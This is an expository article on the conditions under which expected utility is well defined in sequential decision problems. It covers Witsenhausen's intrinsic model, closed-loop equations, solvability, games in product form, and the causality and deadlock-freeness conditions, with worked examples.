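# When expected utility is well defined in sequential decision problems

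## What has to be in place before an expected utility can be computed

The expected utility of an act is a weighted average, found by multiplying the utility of each possible result (a number for how good it is) by its probability and adding the products. According to the orthodox theory of rational choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it, a person facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value. Game theorists use the same average to compare strategies, and control engineers use it to compare rules for controlling a machine or a network.

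A single bet on a coin has an expected utility. A sequential decision problem is any problem with more than one choice, and the choices need not come in a fixed order. One person's information may depend on what another person does, and play may go on for ever. A plan can then have no expected utility, even if it gives everybody an instruction for every situation.

### The formula and its parts

The state of nature, written ω, represents chance. It includes everything that matters to the problem and that nobody in it chooses, such as the weather or the fall of a die. Ω is the set of all states, and events are suitable sets of states. A probability measure P gives each event a number between 0 and 1. Ω has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

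An agent takes one single decision, so a person who decides three times counts as three agents. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2024), in *Games in Product Form*, adopt this convention too, and it lets them rule out an agent whose information includes the very action he has yet to take, which would lead to paradoxes. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each thing the agent may know. Game theorists call it a strategy and control theorists a control law. A policy profile, written γ, consists of one policy for each agent, and an outcome is the state of nature together with all the actions taken. With V for the utility function, the expected utility of a policy profile is

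E[V(ω, u(ω))]

In the expression E[V(ω, u(ω))], ω is the state, drawn at random, and u(ω) is the list of actions the agents take in that state when they follow their policies. The pair (ω, u(ω)) is the outcome. V assigns the outcome a number, and E averages that number over all states, weighted by P. With finitely many states ω₁, …, ωₙ, this average is P(ω₁)·V(ω₁, u(ω₁)) + … + P(ωₙ)·V(ωₙ, u(ωₙ)).

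Utilities must measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 with an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If utilities only rank outcomes, replacing 5 with 10 preserves the ranking but raises the second average to 5, above the first. The usual remedy is to measure utility using lotteries. If someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, we can assign Cardiff utility 1 and Amsterdam utility 0. Bangkok then has utility 3/4 if the person is indifferent between a holiday there and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

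In a sequential problem, we have to evaluate a whole policy profile, because a single act seldom settles what happens. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who holds an item C and prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A. Somebody offers her B for C at the price of a penny. If she will afterwards swap B for A and A for C, at a penny each time, then accepting the first offer leaves her with C and three pence poorer, rather than with B and one penny poorer. Until her later choices are fixed, accepting has no outcome that can be assigned a utility.

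For the formula to yield a number, three requirements have to hold:

1. Each policy profile, together with each state of nature, fixes exactly one outcome.
2. That outcome varies measurably with the state, so that the probability measure can weigh it.
3. The resulting utilities have an average.

The textbook counts a table of acts and states as adequate only if each act, together with each state, determines the relevant outcome. In a one-shot problem, the modeller can usually meet this requirement by describing the states more finely. If "take the umbrella" and "rain" leave open whether the umbrella breaks, she can split "rain" into rain with strong wind and rain without it. The textbook also requires the states to be independent of the acts, so that the same P applies to every policy. That assumption holds here until the discussion turns to states that depend on the choice.

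### What "measurable" means

Suppose an agent learns only whether a die roll is odd or even. This information divides the six states into two cells, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. The cells form a partition, meaning that they don't overlap and together include every state. The events the agent can tell apart are the unions of cells: odd, even, the whole set (which always happens) and the empty set (which never does). These four events form a σ-field, which is a collection of events that includes the whole set, the complement of every event in the collection, and the union of any finite or countably infinite list of its events. An agent who sees the die has a larger σ-field, with all 64 subsets of the six faces. On a finite set, every σ-field comes from a partition in this way. Heymann and colleagues draw their agents' information as cells around groups of outcomes rather than states, because an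 agent may also learn something about what other agents have done.

A function is measurable with respect to a σ-field if, for every measurable set of values, the points where the function takes a value in that set form an event in the field. In the finite case, this means the function is constant on each cell. For an agent who learns only the number's parity, the policy "bet if the number is even" is measurable. "Bet if the number is six" isn't, because he would have to distinguish 6 from 2 and 4 to follow it. Requiring a policy to be measurable therefore means requiring the agent to use only the information he has.

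Applied to outcomes, the same condition instead determines whether they can have an expectation under P. Suppose that P itself covers only parity, giving probability 1/2 to odd and 1/2 to even but assigning no probabilities to the single faces. A prize of 10 for an even number has an expected value of 5, however the probability is divided among the faces. But P is compatible with any expected number of spots from 1.5, if the die only ever shows 1 or 2, to 5.5, if it only ever shows 5 or 6. The number of spots isn't measurable with respect to the events that P covers, so it has no expectation under P.

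In a finite problem, the modeller can define P on every subset of Ω, which makes every map from states to actions measurable. On a continuum she can't always do this. Under the usual axioms of set theory, for instance, the interval from 0 to 1 has subsets that cannot be assigned a length without contradicting the ordinary rules for adding lengths. Measurability can then fail, which is why *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) treats it separately from uniqueness. The paper defines a model as solvable if every policy profile determines exactly one list of actions in every state, and it has another term for solvable models in which the resulting map from states to actions is also measurable.

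### When the average itself is missing

Having one outcome per state and a measurable utility does not guarantee that the expected utility is well defined. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, which happens on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and receives utility 2ⁿ if n is odd and −2ⁿ if n is even. Each odd n contributes +1 to the expected utility and each even n contributes −1, so the gains alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity. Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives partial sums of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which do not converge. No other order gives a finite total either, because each term changes the sum by 1. If two gains are added for every loss, the sum grows without limit.

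Mathematicians average the positive and negative utilities separately, then add the two averages. If both averages are finite, the expected utility is an ordinary number. If only one is infinite, many authors accept plus or minus infinity as the value, though it can't be used to rank two policies that both have the value infinity. If both are infinite, the expected utility is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value. This problem can't arise when all utilities lie between two fixed bounds or when there are only finitely many possible utilities, but it easily arises when rewards accumulate over an infinite horizon.

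### The safe case: a finite tree

A farmer can sow early or late. Late sowing gives a utility of 7 whatever the weather. After early sowing, frost kills the crop with probability 0.3; otherwise the harvest is worth 10. If the crop dies, the farmer sees the damage and decides whether to leave the field alone, which is worth 1, or sow again. The second sowing succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the frost, and is worth 6 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails. Under the convention above, the farmer counts as two agents, one for each decision.

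For example, to trace the policy profile "sow early, and sow again after a frost", we start at the root of the tree. At each of the farmer's decision nodes we follow the branch the policy selects, and at each chance node we follow every branch.

| State of nature | Probability | Course of events | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, second sowing would take | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | early crop lost, second crop harvested | 6 |
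| Frost, second sowing would fail | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | both crops lost | 2 |
| No frost, second sowing would take | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | early crop harvested | 10 |
| No frost, second sowing would fail | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | early crop harvested | 10 |

The expected utility is 0.9 + 0.3 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 8.2. Sowing early and leaving the field alone after a frost has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3, and sowing late has one of 7. The table includes the last two rows, even though nobody sows twice without frost, because a state of nature specifies the outcome of every chance event that could matter under some policy, including events that the present policy never reaches. We can then use the same list of states and the same probabilities for all the policies.

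Expected utility is always well defined in a tree like this one. A policy picks exactly one branch wherever an agent decides, a state picks exactly one wherever chance decides, and every path ends after finitely many steps, so a policy and a state together determine exactly one outcome. Because there are finitely many states, measurability holds automatically and the expected utility is a finite sum, which always exists. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) quotes the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen on this advantage of trees, where one finds the outcome by "following the tree along selected branches, and this is an explicit procedure". Harold Kuhn, whose tree model became standard in game theory, did not need to state uniqueness as a condition because the structure of the tree guarantees it.

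### Two agents who see each other's action

Witsenhausen's own model lists the agents, their possible actions and what each agent knows, but it has no tree and does not specify who moves first. This generality allows a kind of failure that cannot arise in a tree.

Suppose agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, each knows the other's choice, and there is no uncertainty about nature. If both follow the policy "copy the other", both (0,0) and (1,1) are consistent with their policies. Give the first a utility of 2 and the second a utility of 10. There is one state, with probability 1, but it has two possible utilities, and P does not specify how to divide the weight between them. Computing an expected utility therefore requires an added assumption, and the answer depends on it. A weight of p on (1,1) gives 2 + 8p, which can be any number from 2 to 10, and equal weights give 6. Heymann and colleagues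 let such a profile correspond to a set of outcomes, which avoids the added assumption, but a set of outcomes has no average without weights.

Now let a copy b while b does the opposite of a. If a chooses 0, b must choose 1, so a has not copied b. The same contradiction arises if a chooses 1, because b must then choose 0. None of the four combinations of choices satisfies both rules, so there is no outcome to evaluate.

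Each agent has four policies in this problem (always 0, always 1, copy the other agent, and do the opposite), which makes sixteen profiles. In the twelve where at least one agent ignores the other, exactly one outcome is consistent with both policies. Two outcomes are consistent if both agents copy or both do the opposite, and none is if one copies and the other does the opposite. Banning only these four profiles would mean restricting the agents' policies jointly, because no single policy is at fault. Copying, for example, gives exactly one outcome against an agent who always plays 1, and fails only against an agent who also reacts. Restricting each agent's policies separately excludes all four profiles only if one agent is forbidden to react to the other at all, which amounts to taking away that agent's information.

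The problem therefore comes from who knows what, and a finer description of the state of nature can't fix it as it did in the umbrella example. If only b sees the other's action, the problem disappears, because a acts, b's policy determines b's action, and each profile has exactly one consistent outcome. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* makes the general point that, without a tree, the closed-loop equations, which require every action to equal what its policy prescribes, may have no solution, one solution or many.

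Two people can't each wait for the other's choice before choosing, so the example seems to describe something that could never happen. The same mistake can still get into a model, because each agent's information and policy look reasonable on their own. The circularity appears only when the agents are considered together, and it may be far from obvious in a model with many agents.

### Having a value, having a best policy, finding it

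Whether policies have expected utilities is a separate question from whether one of them is best. In *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, Andersland and Teneketzis pose the first question as whether a problem's control policies "possess expected rewards". Every policy in a problem can have an expected utility even if none is best. Suppose an agent can name any number smaller than 1 and receives that number as utility. Every policy has a value, but for each one there is another with a higher value, because the values approach 1 and no policy reaches it. Neither information nor circular dependence causes this.

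Proving that an optimal policy exists can be hard even when the order of decisions is fixed in advance. Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, studies problems of this kind in which observations and actions come from a broad class of well-behaved spaces that includes finite sets and the real line. He shows that a step-by-step method of optimisation is well posed for these problems, then proves that optimal policies exist under further conditions.

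Finding the best policy is harder still. In a finite problem one exists if every profile has a value, since a finite list of numbers has a largest one, but the list may be extremely long. An agent who reads ten yes-or-no signals and then picks one of two actions has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. If he is alone, the search splits into 1,024 small problems, one for each pattern of signals. With several agents who know different things, it generally doesn't split, because one agent's best reaction to a signal depends on another's whole policy. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) considers a model of Witsenhausen's with several observation posts and several control stations. Each station acts at each time step on some part of the observations and actions so far, so no circle of the copying kind can arise. According to the paper, deriving general optimality conditions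 for this model, which would let one recognise a best policy, was still an open problem.

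## Decisions that depend on one another: the closed-loop equations

When two agents see each other's actions, the problem comes from what each agent knows, so a modeller who wants to rule it out has to examine their information. Witsenhausen introduced what control theorists call the intrinsic model in 1971 and extended it in 1975. In *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited*, Simpson and Yüksel (2022) find only modest progress on systems without a fixed order of decisions since the early work of Witsenhausen, Andersland and Teneketzis, apart from a few recent studies, mainly by game theorists.

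### The parts of the model

The intrinsic model consists of:

- a finite list of agents, numbered 1 to N, each of whom takes one action;
- nature, which comprises the set Ω of states, a σ-field B of events in Ω, and a probability measure P on B;
- a set Uᵏ of possible actions for each agent k, with its own σ-field;
- the product space Ω × U¹ × … × Uᴺ, whose points are the outcomes, each consisting of a state and one action for every agent;
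- an information field Jᵏ for each agent k, which is a σ-field of events in the product space.

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* has a small example. A coin lands heads or tails. Bob sees the coin and picks left or right. Alice sees both the coin and Bob's choice, and picks top or bottom. The product space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. Bob's information field divides them into two cells of four, one for heads and one for tails. Alice's divides them into four cells of two, and the two outcomes in each cell differ only in her action. Each agent's policy must be constant on each of that agent's cells, so Bob has 2² = 4 policies and Alice has 2⁴ = 16.

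An engineer would normally include the agents' instruments in the model too. Agent k reads a measurement yᵏ = hᵏ(ω, u), where u is the list of all actions, and chooses the action uᵏ = gᵏ(yᵏ). Teneketzis's 1997 survey, *On Information Structures and Nonsequential Stochastic Control*, explains how Witsenhausen eliminated the measurements. Substituting the first equation into the second gives uᵏ = gᵏ(hᵏ(ω, u)), which makes the action a function γᵏ of the state and the actions alone. The measurement then matters only through the outcomes it allows the agent to tell apart. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer show different numbers but give the same information field, so an agent can follow the same policies with either. The model therefore replaces the measurement with its information field Jᵏ and requires γᵏ to be measurable with respect to Jᵏ. Simpson and Yüksel keep the measurements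 and derive the fields from them, because their method changes the measurements' probability distribution.

The model also leaves out clock time. The numbers 1 to N are only names, and the model relates all the actions and all the information at once. This avoids some arbitrary choices. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, point out that a tree for two simultaneous moves has to put one of the players first, though nothing in the situation determines which. Where there is a real order, the information fields show it. If the follower's field includes the leader's action but the leader's field doesn't include the follower's action, only the leader can go first.

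Chance events that happen late in the play don't need dates either, because ω already contains them. Teneketzis similarly handles randomised policies by adding a randomising device to the state of nature and specifying in the information fields who observes it. If an agent sometimes doesn't get a turn, we can model it as still acting in those cases, but with actions that make no difference.

### One equation for each agent

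Given a state ω and a policy profile γ, every agent's action must be the one his policy prescribes:

uᵏ = γᵏ(ω, u), for k = 1, …, N

These are the closed-loop equations. The list u appears on both sides because each agent may respond to what the others do. A solution is a fixed point, meaning that putting u into the right-hand side gives the same u back.

In the coin example, Bob's equation has no actions on its right-hand side, so the coin and his policy determine his action. We then put that action into Alice's equation to get hers. If every agent's policy responds to another agent's action, no equation can be solved first, and we have to solve them all together.

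A model is solvable (property S) if the closed-loop equations have exactly one solution for every policy profile and every state of nature. Each profile γ then has a solution map uᵧ, which sends each state ω to the list of actions that solves the equations. Solvability with measurability (property SM) also requires every solution map to be measurable, meaning that for any measurable set C of action lists, the states ω for which uᵧ(ω) lies in C form an event in B.

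### Why an agent can't observe his own action

Suppose an agent with two actions could observe the one he is about to take. Both actions would be consistent with the policy "do what I am doing", and neither would be consistent with "do the other thing". *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* proves that no agent in a solvable model has such information, which Witsenhausen had stated without proof.

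The proof starts from an event E in agent a's information field and two outcomes, one inside E and one outside, that differ only in a's action. He plays x in the first and x′ in the second. Let every other agent play the action he takes in both outcomes, regardless of what he learns. These constant policies use no information, so they are available to every agent. Let a play x if E occurs and x′ if it doesn't. Both outcomes then satisfy all the equations in the same state, so the model isn't solvable.

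This property, absence of self-information, is necessary for solvability but not sufficient, since two agents who copy each other have it and their problem is still not solvable. It allows memory, because a person who recalls what she did yesterday counts as two agents, and today's agent observes the action of yesterday's. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (Buchholtzer and De Lara, 2025) makes absence of self-information part of the model's definition.

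Solvability also prevents an agent from learning about his own action indirectly, through another agent who reacts to it. As long as the other agents keep their policies, an agent can't change what he observes in a given state by changing his own policy.

To see why, suppose he could. Then in some state he hears a bell and plays x under one policy, but hears no bell and plays x′ under another. Since the model is solvable, x always leads to the bell in that state and x′ always leads to silence, given the others' policies. Now suppose his policy is to play x′ if he hears the bell and x if he doesn't. If the bell rings, he plays x′, which leads to silence. If it doesn't ring, he plays x, which leads to the bell. The closed-loop equations therefore have no solution, which contradicts solvability.

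### From the solution map to an expected reward

Let V be a bounded, measurable reward function on the outcomes. If the model has property SM, every policy profile γ has an expected reward.

1. By property S, each state ω has exactly one solution uᵧ(ω) and therefore exactly one outcome, (ω, uᵧ(ω)).
2. This outcome varies measurably with the state. Consider the event that the state lies in A and the list of actions lies in C. The states that lead to it are those in A for which uᵧ(ω) lies in C, and they form the intersection of two events in B. Events of this kind generate the σ-field of the product space, so the states that lead to any other event in it also form an event in B.
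3. The reward V(ω, uᵧ(ω)) is a measurable function of a measurable function, and so is measurable itself. It now depends on ω alone.
4. If V always lies between 0 and M, the average E[V(ω, uᵧ(ω))] exists and lies between 0 and M too.

We use P only in the last step, so the argument works for any probability measure on B. The argument also gives a probability distribution over outcomes for every profile, in which the probability of an event in the product space is the probability of the set of states that lead to it.

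The bounds on V can be looser. Teneketzis assumes a bounded, non-negative reward. Simpson and Yüksel minimise a cost that is non-negative but may be unbounded, so an expected cost may be infinite but is never undefined. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* requires only an upper bound on utility and allows a utility of minus infinity, which is convenient for marking outcomes that violate a constraint. The upper bound keeps the expected gains finite, so infinity minus infinity can't arise.

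### When solvability is enough

For most models, property SM follows from property S. Teneketzis reports a theorem with two cases. In the easier one, every agent has a countable set of actions, meaning that we could write them in a finite or infinite list.

A list of actions u is the solution in the states ω that satisfy γ¹(ω, u) = u¹, γ²(ω, u) = u², …, γᴺ(ω, u) = uᴺ. Because the policies are measurable, each of these conditions defines an event in B for a fixed u, and so do all N conditions together. There are only countably many lists u, so the set of states that lead to some set C of lists is a countable union of such events, which is also in B.

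With a continuum of actions, the union may be uncountable, but a σ-field need only be closed under countable unions. Let G be the set of all pairs (ω, u) that satisfy the closed-loop equations. The set of states whose solution lies in C is the projection onto Ω of the part of G where u lies in C. Even in the plane, the projection of a Borel set (a set built from rectangles by countable unions and complements) onto a line need not be a Borel set.

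The theorem's other case avoids this problem by requiring Ω and the action sets to be Souslin spaces. Souslin sets are, roughly, projections of Borel sets, and by a classical result a set is measurable if both it and its complement are Souslin. The set of states whose solution lies in C is such a projection, and so is the set of states whose solution lies outside C. Solvability means that every state has exactly one solution, so these two sets are complements and both are measurable.

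The Souslin spaces include all standard Borel spaces, such as the real line and n-dimensional space, and Teneketzis concludes that S and SM are equivalent in most cases of interest. In more general spaces, the classical result doesn't apply, and the projection of a measurable set may lie outside the σ-field. Whether S implies SM in general was still an open question when he wrote.

All of this assumes that the policies are measurable. In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, one agent offers a share x between 0 and 1, and another sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. If the responder follows the rule "accept if x is in A", the closed-loop equations have exactly one solution for any set A of offers. But if the first agent draws the offer uniformly at random from the interval and A has no well-defined length, then acceptance has no probability, and a reward that depends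 on it has no expectation. The model excludes such policies by giving the responder an information field that contains only the Borel sets of offers, which is slightly less than perfect information. Someone who judges a profile by its worst outcome over all states, instead of by an average, doesn't need this restriction.

### Two solutions in both states

Teneketzis shows what happens without solvability using an example with two agents, two states of nature and two actions per agent. He chooses a pair of policies for which the closed-loop equations have two solutions in each state. This happens when each agent copies the other's action. Suppose the states, A and B, are equally likely and the rewards are as follows.

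| State of nature | Reward if both play 0 | Reward if both play 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 2 |

To compute an average, we have to pick one solution in each state, which we can do in four ways. The average is 3 if we pick (0,0) in both states or (1,1) in both, 1 if we pick (0,0) in A and (1,1) in B, and 5 if we pick (1,1) in A and (0,0) in B. With n states there would be 2ⁿ choices. With a continuum of states, we could pick (1,1) on a set of states that has no defined probability and (0,0) everywhere else, and the resulting reward might not be measurable. Teneketzis concludes that the expected reward doesn't exist and that the optimisation problem isn't well-posed.

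Expected reward can be well defined even with several solutions, provided they all have the same reward. If the agents receive 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, copying has an expected reward of 1, whichever solution occurs. Teneketzis allows for this by requiring either a unique outcome or a unique reward. But with a different reward function for the same agents, the solutions could have different rewards, and the expected reward would no longer be well defined.

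### All policies, not only the ones in use

Solvability requires that for every γ and every ω, there is exactly one u. The order of the quantifiers matters because it lets the solution vary with both the profile and the state. A weaker condition fixes one γ and requires exactly one u for each ω. If the solution map is measurable, this is enough to give that profile an expected reward, but it leaves open whether any other profile has one.

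Suppose two agents each choose a real number. Each sees the other's number and a random disturbance, and responds linearly:

u¹ = c₁u² + ω₁ and u² = c₂u¹ + ω₂

Substituting the second equation into the first gives (1 − c₁c₂)u¹ = ω₁ + c₁ω₂. If both coefficients are 1/2, then u¹ = (4/3)ω₁ + (2/3)ω₂, and the equations have exactly one solution in every state. If the first agent changes his coefficient to 2, then c₁c₂ = 1 and the left-hand side is zero. The equations now have no solution unless ω₁ + 2ω₂ = 0, in which case they have infinitely many. The model therefore isn't solvable, even though every pair of coefficients whose product differs from 1 gives a unique solution in every state.

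A search for the best coefficients has to compare different profiles, some of which have no value, though this may not matter to a designer who has already settled on 1/2 and 1/2. The problem is worse in a game. To check whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy, we need to know what would happen after each such change, and here the change from 1/2 to 2 has no outcome.

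Teneketzis distinguishes conditions that hold for all policy profiles from conditions that hold only for particular ones, and notes that in some problems only some of the non-trivial profiles have expected rewards. A designer can therefore try to restrict the profiles instead of changing the information. Solvability depends only on the information structure, so we can check it before we know the policies, the probabilities or the rewards. But it is stronger than necessary for any single expected reward to be well defined. For example, it requires a unique solution even in states that have probability zero, which can't affect an expected reward.

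### Games, causal models and electricity prices

The intrinsic model has agents but no players or preferences. Heymann and colleagues added these in 2020 for finite problems, and later extended the representation to continuous action sets and infinitely many agents under the name "games in product form". They group the agents into players and call solvability "playability". In the expected-utility version, each player has a utility function and a belief, the player's own probability measure over the states. All the players share one solution map, because the map depends on the policies and not on anyone's belief. Players who disagree about the probabilities therefore still agree about what would happen in each state. Heymann and colleagues have so far used the representation mainly for a version of Kuhn's theorem on randomised strategies.

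Causal inference uses equations of the same form. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own random disturbance. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* gives each variable an information field, as if it were an agent. The usual diagram has an arrow wherever one variable depends on another, while a field can also express that the dependence exists only under certain conditions. Fields also allow cycles, which the usual diagrams exclude. The paper uses these fields to replace the three rules of Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a method for inferring the effects of interventions from observed data, with a single condition. It also describes a system with cycles in which this condition reveals an independence that an earlier method misses, and it traces the difference to whether the variables are discrete or continuous.

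Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Its equation then becomes a constant, which requires no information, so we can describe the intervention as shrinking the variable's information field to the trivial one, which contains only the empty set and the whole space. The paper's own diagram adds an intervention variable, which the affected variable can then depend on.

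Constant policies are available in every model, so a solvable model still has exactly one outcome per state after any such intervention. Uniqueness under the actual equations alone doesn't guarantee this. In the linear example, a third variable could normally set c₁ to 1/2. If an outside intervention then set c₁ to 2, the equations would no longer have a solution.

*Universal Decision Models* (Mahadevan, 2021) goes further and treats causal models, games and reinforcement learning together because they all involve solving fixed-point equations. But the closed-loop equations determine what happens under given policies, whereas the equations for best responses in a game, or for optimal behaviour in reinforcement learning, help to choose among policies, which presupposes that the policies already have values.

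Buchholtzer and De Lara apply games in product form to demand response, in which an electricity supplier uses prices or other incentives to get consumers to change when and how much power they use. In one of their examples, a supplier sets peak and off-peak prices at the start of the year, and a consumer decides each day how much power to use. The game has two players and 366 agents, one for the supplier and 365 for the consumer. The state of nature can include the temperature, spot market prices and the consumer's reluctance to shift consumption.

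If each agent sees at most the state and the earlier decisions, solving the 366 closed-loop equations is straightforward. The supplier's policy gives the prices, the prices and the state give the first day's consumption, and so on through the year. The difficult modelling question is what each agent knows, for instance whether the supplier can observe the consumer's reluctance. Buchholtzer and De Lara argue that the literature on demand response often overlooks such questions. To make them explicit, they recast several published models in product form, and they also model Thailand's demand response programme. They record separately what each player knows about the other's utility function and beliefs. This knowledge affects which kinds of equilibrium one can define, but not the closed-loop equations or the solution map.

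## When the decisions can be put in an order

If only one of two agents sees the other's action, we can solve the closed-loop equations one at a time, as we did for Bob and Alice. The method also works with more agents, provided that at every step some remaining agent's information depends only on the state and on actions we have already computed. It fails if, at some step, every remaining agent's information depends on the action of another remaining agent. Several conditions rule this out, and they differ mainly in how much the order of decisions may vary.

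### One order for every outcome

The strictest condition is that the structure is sequential. We can then number the agents so that agent k's information depends only on the state and on the actions of agents 1 to k − 1. J¹ contains only events about the state, J² only events about the state and u¹, and so on. For three agents the closed-loop equations become

u¹ = γ¹(ω)

u² = γ²(ω, u¹)

u³ = γ³(ω, u¹, u²)

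Substituting each line into the next makes every action a function of ω alone. This function is measurable because it is built from measurable functions, so a sequential structure has property SM even in spaces where the theorem about Souslin spaces doesn't apply. In the linear example, where two agents respond to each other's numbers, the equations had no unique solution when c₁c₂ = 1. If the second agent can't see the first one's number, c₂ is zero, and the equations have a unique solution for every c₁.

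The order limits what an agent may know, but an agent may know much less than the order allows. The last agent to act may have seen nothing, and if no agent sees another's action, all N! orders of the N agents work equally well. Yüksel calls a sequential team problem (one in which all agents share the same cost) dynamic if at least one agent's action affects another's information.

Whether an order exists depends on the information fields, so changing a field can destroy it. *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding* (2024), a paper on games in product form, points out that a modeller can change what the players know without changing the product set on which the game is defined, while in a tree, letting a player see a coin toss earlier may require a different tree. In the example where Alice sees Bob's choice, letting Bob see Alice's choice as well only requires a larger field for Bob. The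 product set stays the same, so a reader cannot tell from it that the order is gone. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* draws the same contrast with Pearl's causal diagrams, which have a fixed ordering of the variables.

### An order that depends on a coin

The order doesn't have to be fixed. For example, a fair coin could decide which of two agents moves first. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, both see the coin, and whoever moves second also sees the first one's action. Agent 1 plays 1 when he is first, agent 2 plays 0 when he is first, and each copies the other when he is second. The utility is 6 if both play 1, and 2 if both play 0.

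| Coin | Who moves first | Closed-loop equations | Actions (u¹, u²) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Agent 1 | u¹ = 1, u² = u¹ | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Tails | Agent 2 | u² = 0, u¹ = u² | (0, 0) | 2 |

The expected utility is ½ · 6 + ½ · 2 = 4, although nobody fixed the order in advance. Each agent's policy has to cover three situations (being first, being second after a 0, and being second after a 1), so each agent has 2³ = 8 policies. All 8 · 8 = 64 profiles give exactly one outcome after heads and exactly one after tails, so expected utility is well defined for each of them.

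If we draw an arrow from each agent to anyone who may observe his action, the arrows here form a circle from agent 1 to agent 2 and back. But no single state contains both arrows, so outcomes are still unique. The absence of circles is therefore sufficient but not necessary for unique outcomes.

Treating "whoever moves first" and "whoever moves second" as the agents could restore a fixed order. This works well in theory, but the agents in a network are usually devices at particular places, each running its own program, and a designer wants to know what each device should do.

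The order can also depend on actions. Suppose agent 1 chooses which of agents 2 and 3 goes next, and the last agent sees what the middle one did. If agent 1's policy always names agent 2, the policies alone determine the order, but if it names agent 2 in dry weather and agent 3 in wet weather, the order also depends on the weather. Teneketzis distinguishes systems whose order varies only with the policy profile from systems whose order also varies with uncontrolled inputs, such as the weather.

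### Deadlock

Allowing the order to vary makes deadlock possible, a situation in which no remaining agent can act because each is waiting for another to act. In a database, one transaction may have locked record A and need record B, while another has locked B and needs A, so neither can finish. Teneketzis lists databases, packet-switched networks, flexible manufacturing systems and networks of detectors as systems whose actions depend on one another in ways that may differ from one occasion to the next.

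An agent in such a system may not know whether it is moving first or second. Suppose we change the coin example so that neither agent sees the coin, but each has a lamp. Agent 1's lamp lights up only if the coin lands tails and agent 2 plays 1. Agent 2's lamp lights up only if the coin lands heads and agent 1 plays 1. If agent 1's lamp is dark, agent 1 may be moving first, or may be moving second after agent 2 played 0. Each state still has an order in which we can compute the actions. After heads, agent 1's lamp stays dark whatever agent 2 does, so we can compute agent 1's action first and then work out what agent 2 sees. After tails, we start with agent 2.

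To run this system, however, agent 1 needs to know when his reading is final. An instrument could report "dark" as soon as the coin lands heads. A slower one might wait for agent 2's action, even though after heads that action can't affect the lamp. Both instruments eventually give the same reading in every outcome, so they have the same information field. But with the slow instrument, after heads each agent waits for the other.

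Teneketzis uses an example of this form to show that the information fields determine whether the system can be built without deadlock, but not whether a particular device will deadlock. The quick instrument has to monitor the state alone and, at the same time, the state together with u², which takes more input ports and processors. How to balance that extra hardware against the gain from running more actions in parallel was an open problem when he wrote.

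### Deadlock-freeness, causal implementability and causality

Witsenhausen called his condition for a workable order causality, or property C. Andersland and Teneketzis later found a weaker-looking condition, causal implementability (CI), which exactly characterises the structures that are free of deadlock (DF). In words:

- **DF:** for every policy profile and every state, there is an order of the agents in which nobody's action depends on itself or on the actions that follow.
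- **CI:** for every outcome, there is an order in which each agent's information at that outcome depends only on the state and on the actions of the agents before him.
- **C:** there is a rule for ordering the agents that satisfies CI and also makes the choice of the next agent depend, measurably, only on the state and the actions taken so far. Each agent's information has to depend measurably on these things too.

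CI and C are conditions on information alone, whereas DF is a condition on policies, so a modeller can check CI without going through the policy profiles one by one.

To write DF in symbols, fix γ and ω and let s = (s₁, …, s_N) be the order, where s₁ acts first. DF requires that, for each k, agent sₖ's policy gives the same action in every outcome (ω, u) in which the earlier agents take the actions that their own policies have already given them.

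For CI we need an order function φ, which assigns an order s = φ(ω, u) to every outcome. Let Zₖ be the set of outcomes that have the same state as (ω, u) and the same actions for the first k − 1 agents in s. The actions of agent sₖ and of everybody after him vary freely within Zₖ. Property CI holds if, for some φ, the following is true at every outcome and every position k:

E ∩ Zₖ = ∅ or E ∩ Zₖ = Zₖ, for every event E in the information field of agent sₖ

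In other words, agent sₖ can't tell any two members of Zₖ apart. In the coin example, if the coin lands heads, Z₁ consists of the four outcomes with heads. Agent 1 learns only that he is first, so his information doesn't divide Z₁. If two agents always see each other's action, agent 1's information divides Z₁ according to u² and agent 2's divides it according to u¹, so neither can go first and CI fails.

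Property C looks at all outcomes with the same beginning together. For a list s = (s₁, …, sₖ) of k different agents, let Hₛ be the set of outcomes whose order under φ begins with that list. Let F be the σ-field of events that depend only on the state and on the actions of s₁ to sₖ₋₁; for k = 1, these are simply the events about the state. Property C holds if there is a φ such that, for every list s,

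E ∩ Hₛ belongs to F, for every event E in the information field of agent sₖ

A sequential structure is one that satisfies CI with a constant φ. The theorems, as Teneketzis reports them, connect these conditions with unique outcomes and expected rewards:

1. C implies SM and DF.
2. CI and DF are equivalent.
3. CI implies SM.

C therefore implies CI. Both C and CI imply SM, but SM implies neither, because some structures have a unique outcome for every profile even though their agents can't be put in any such order.

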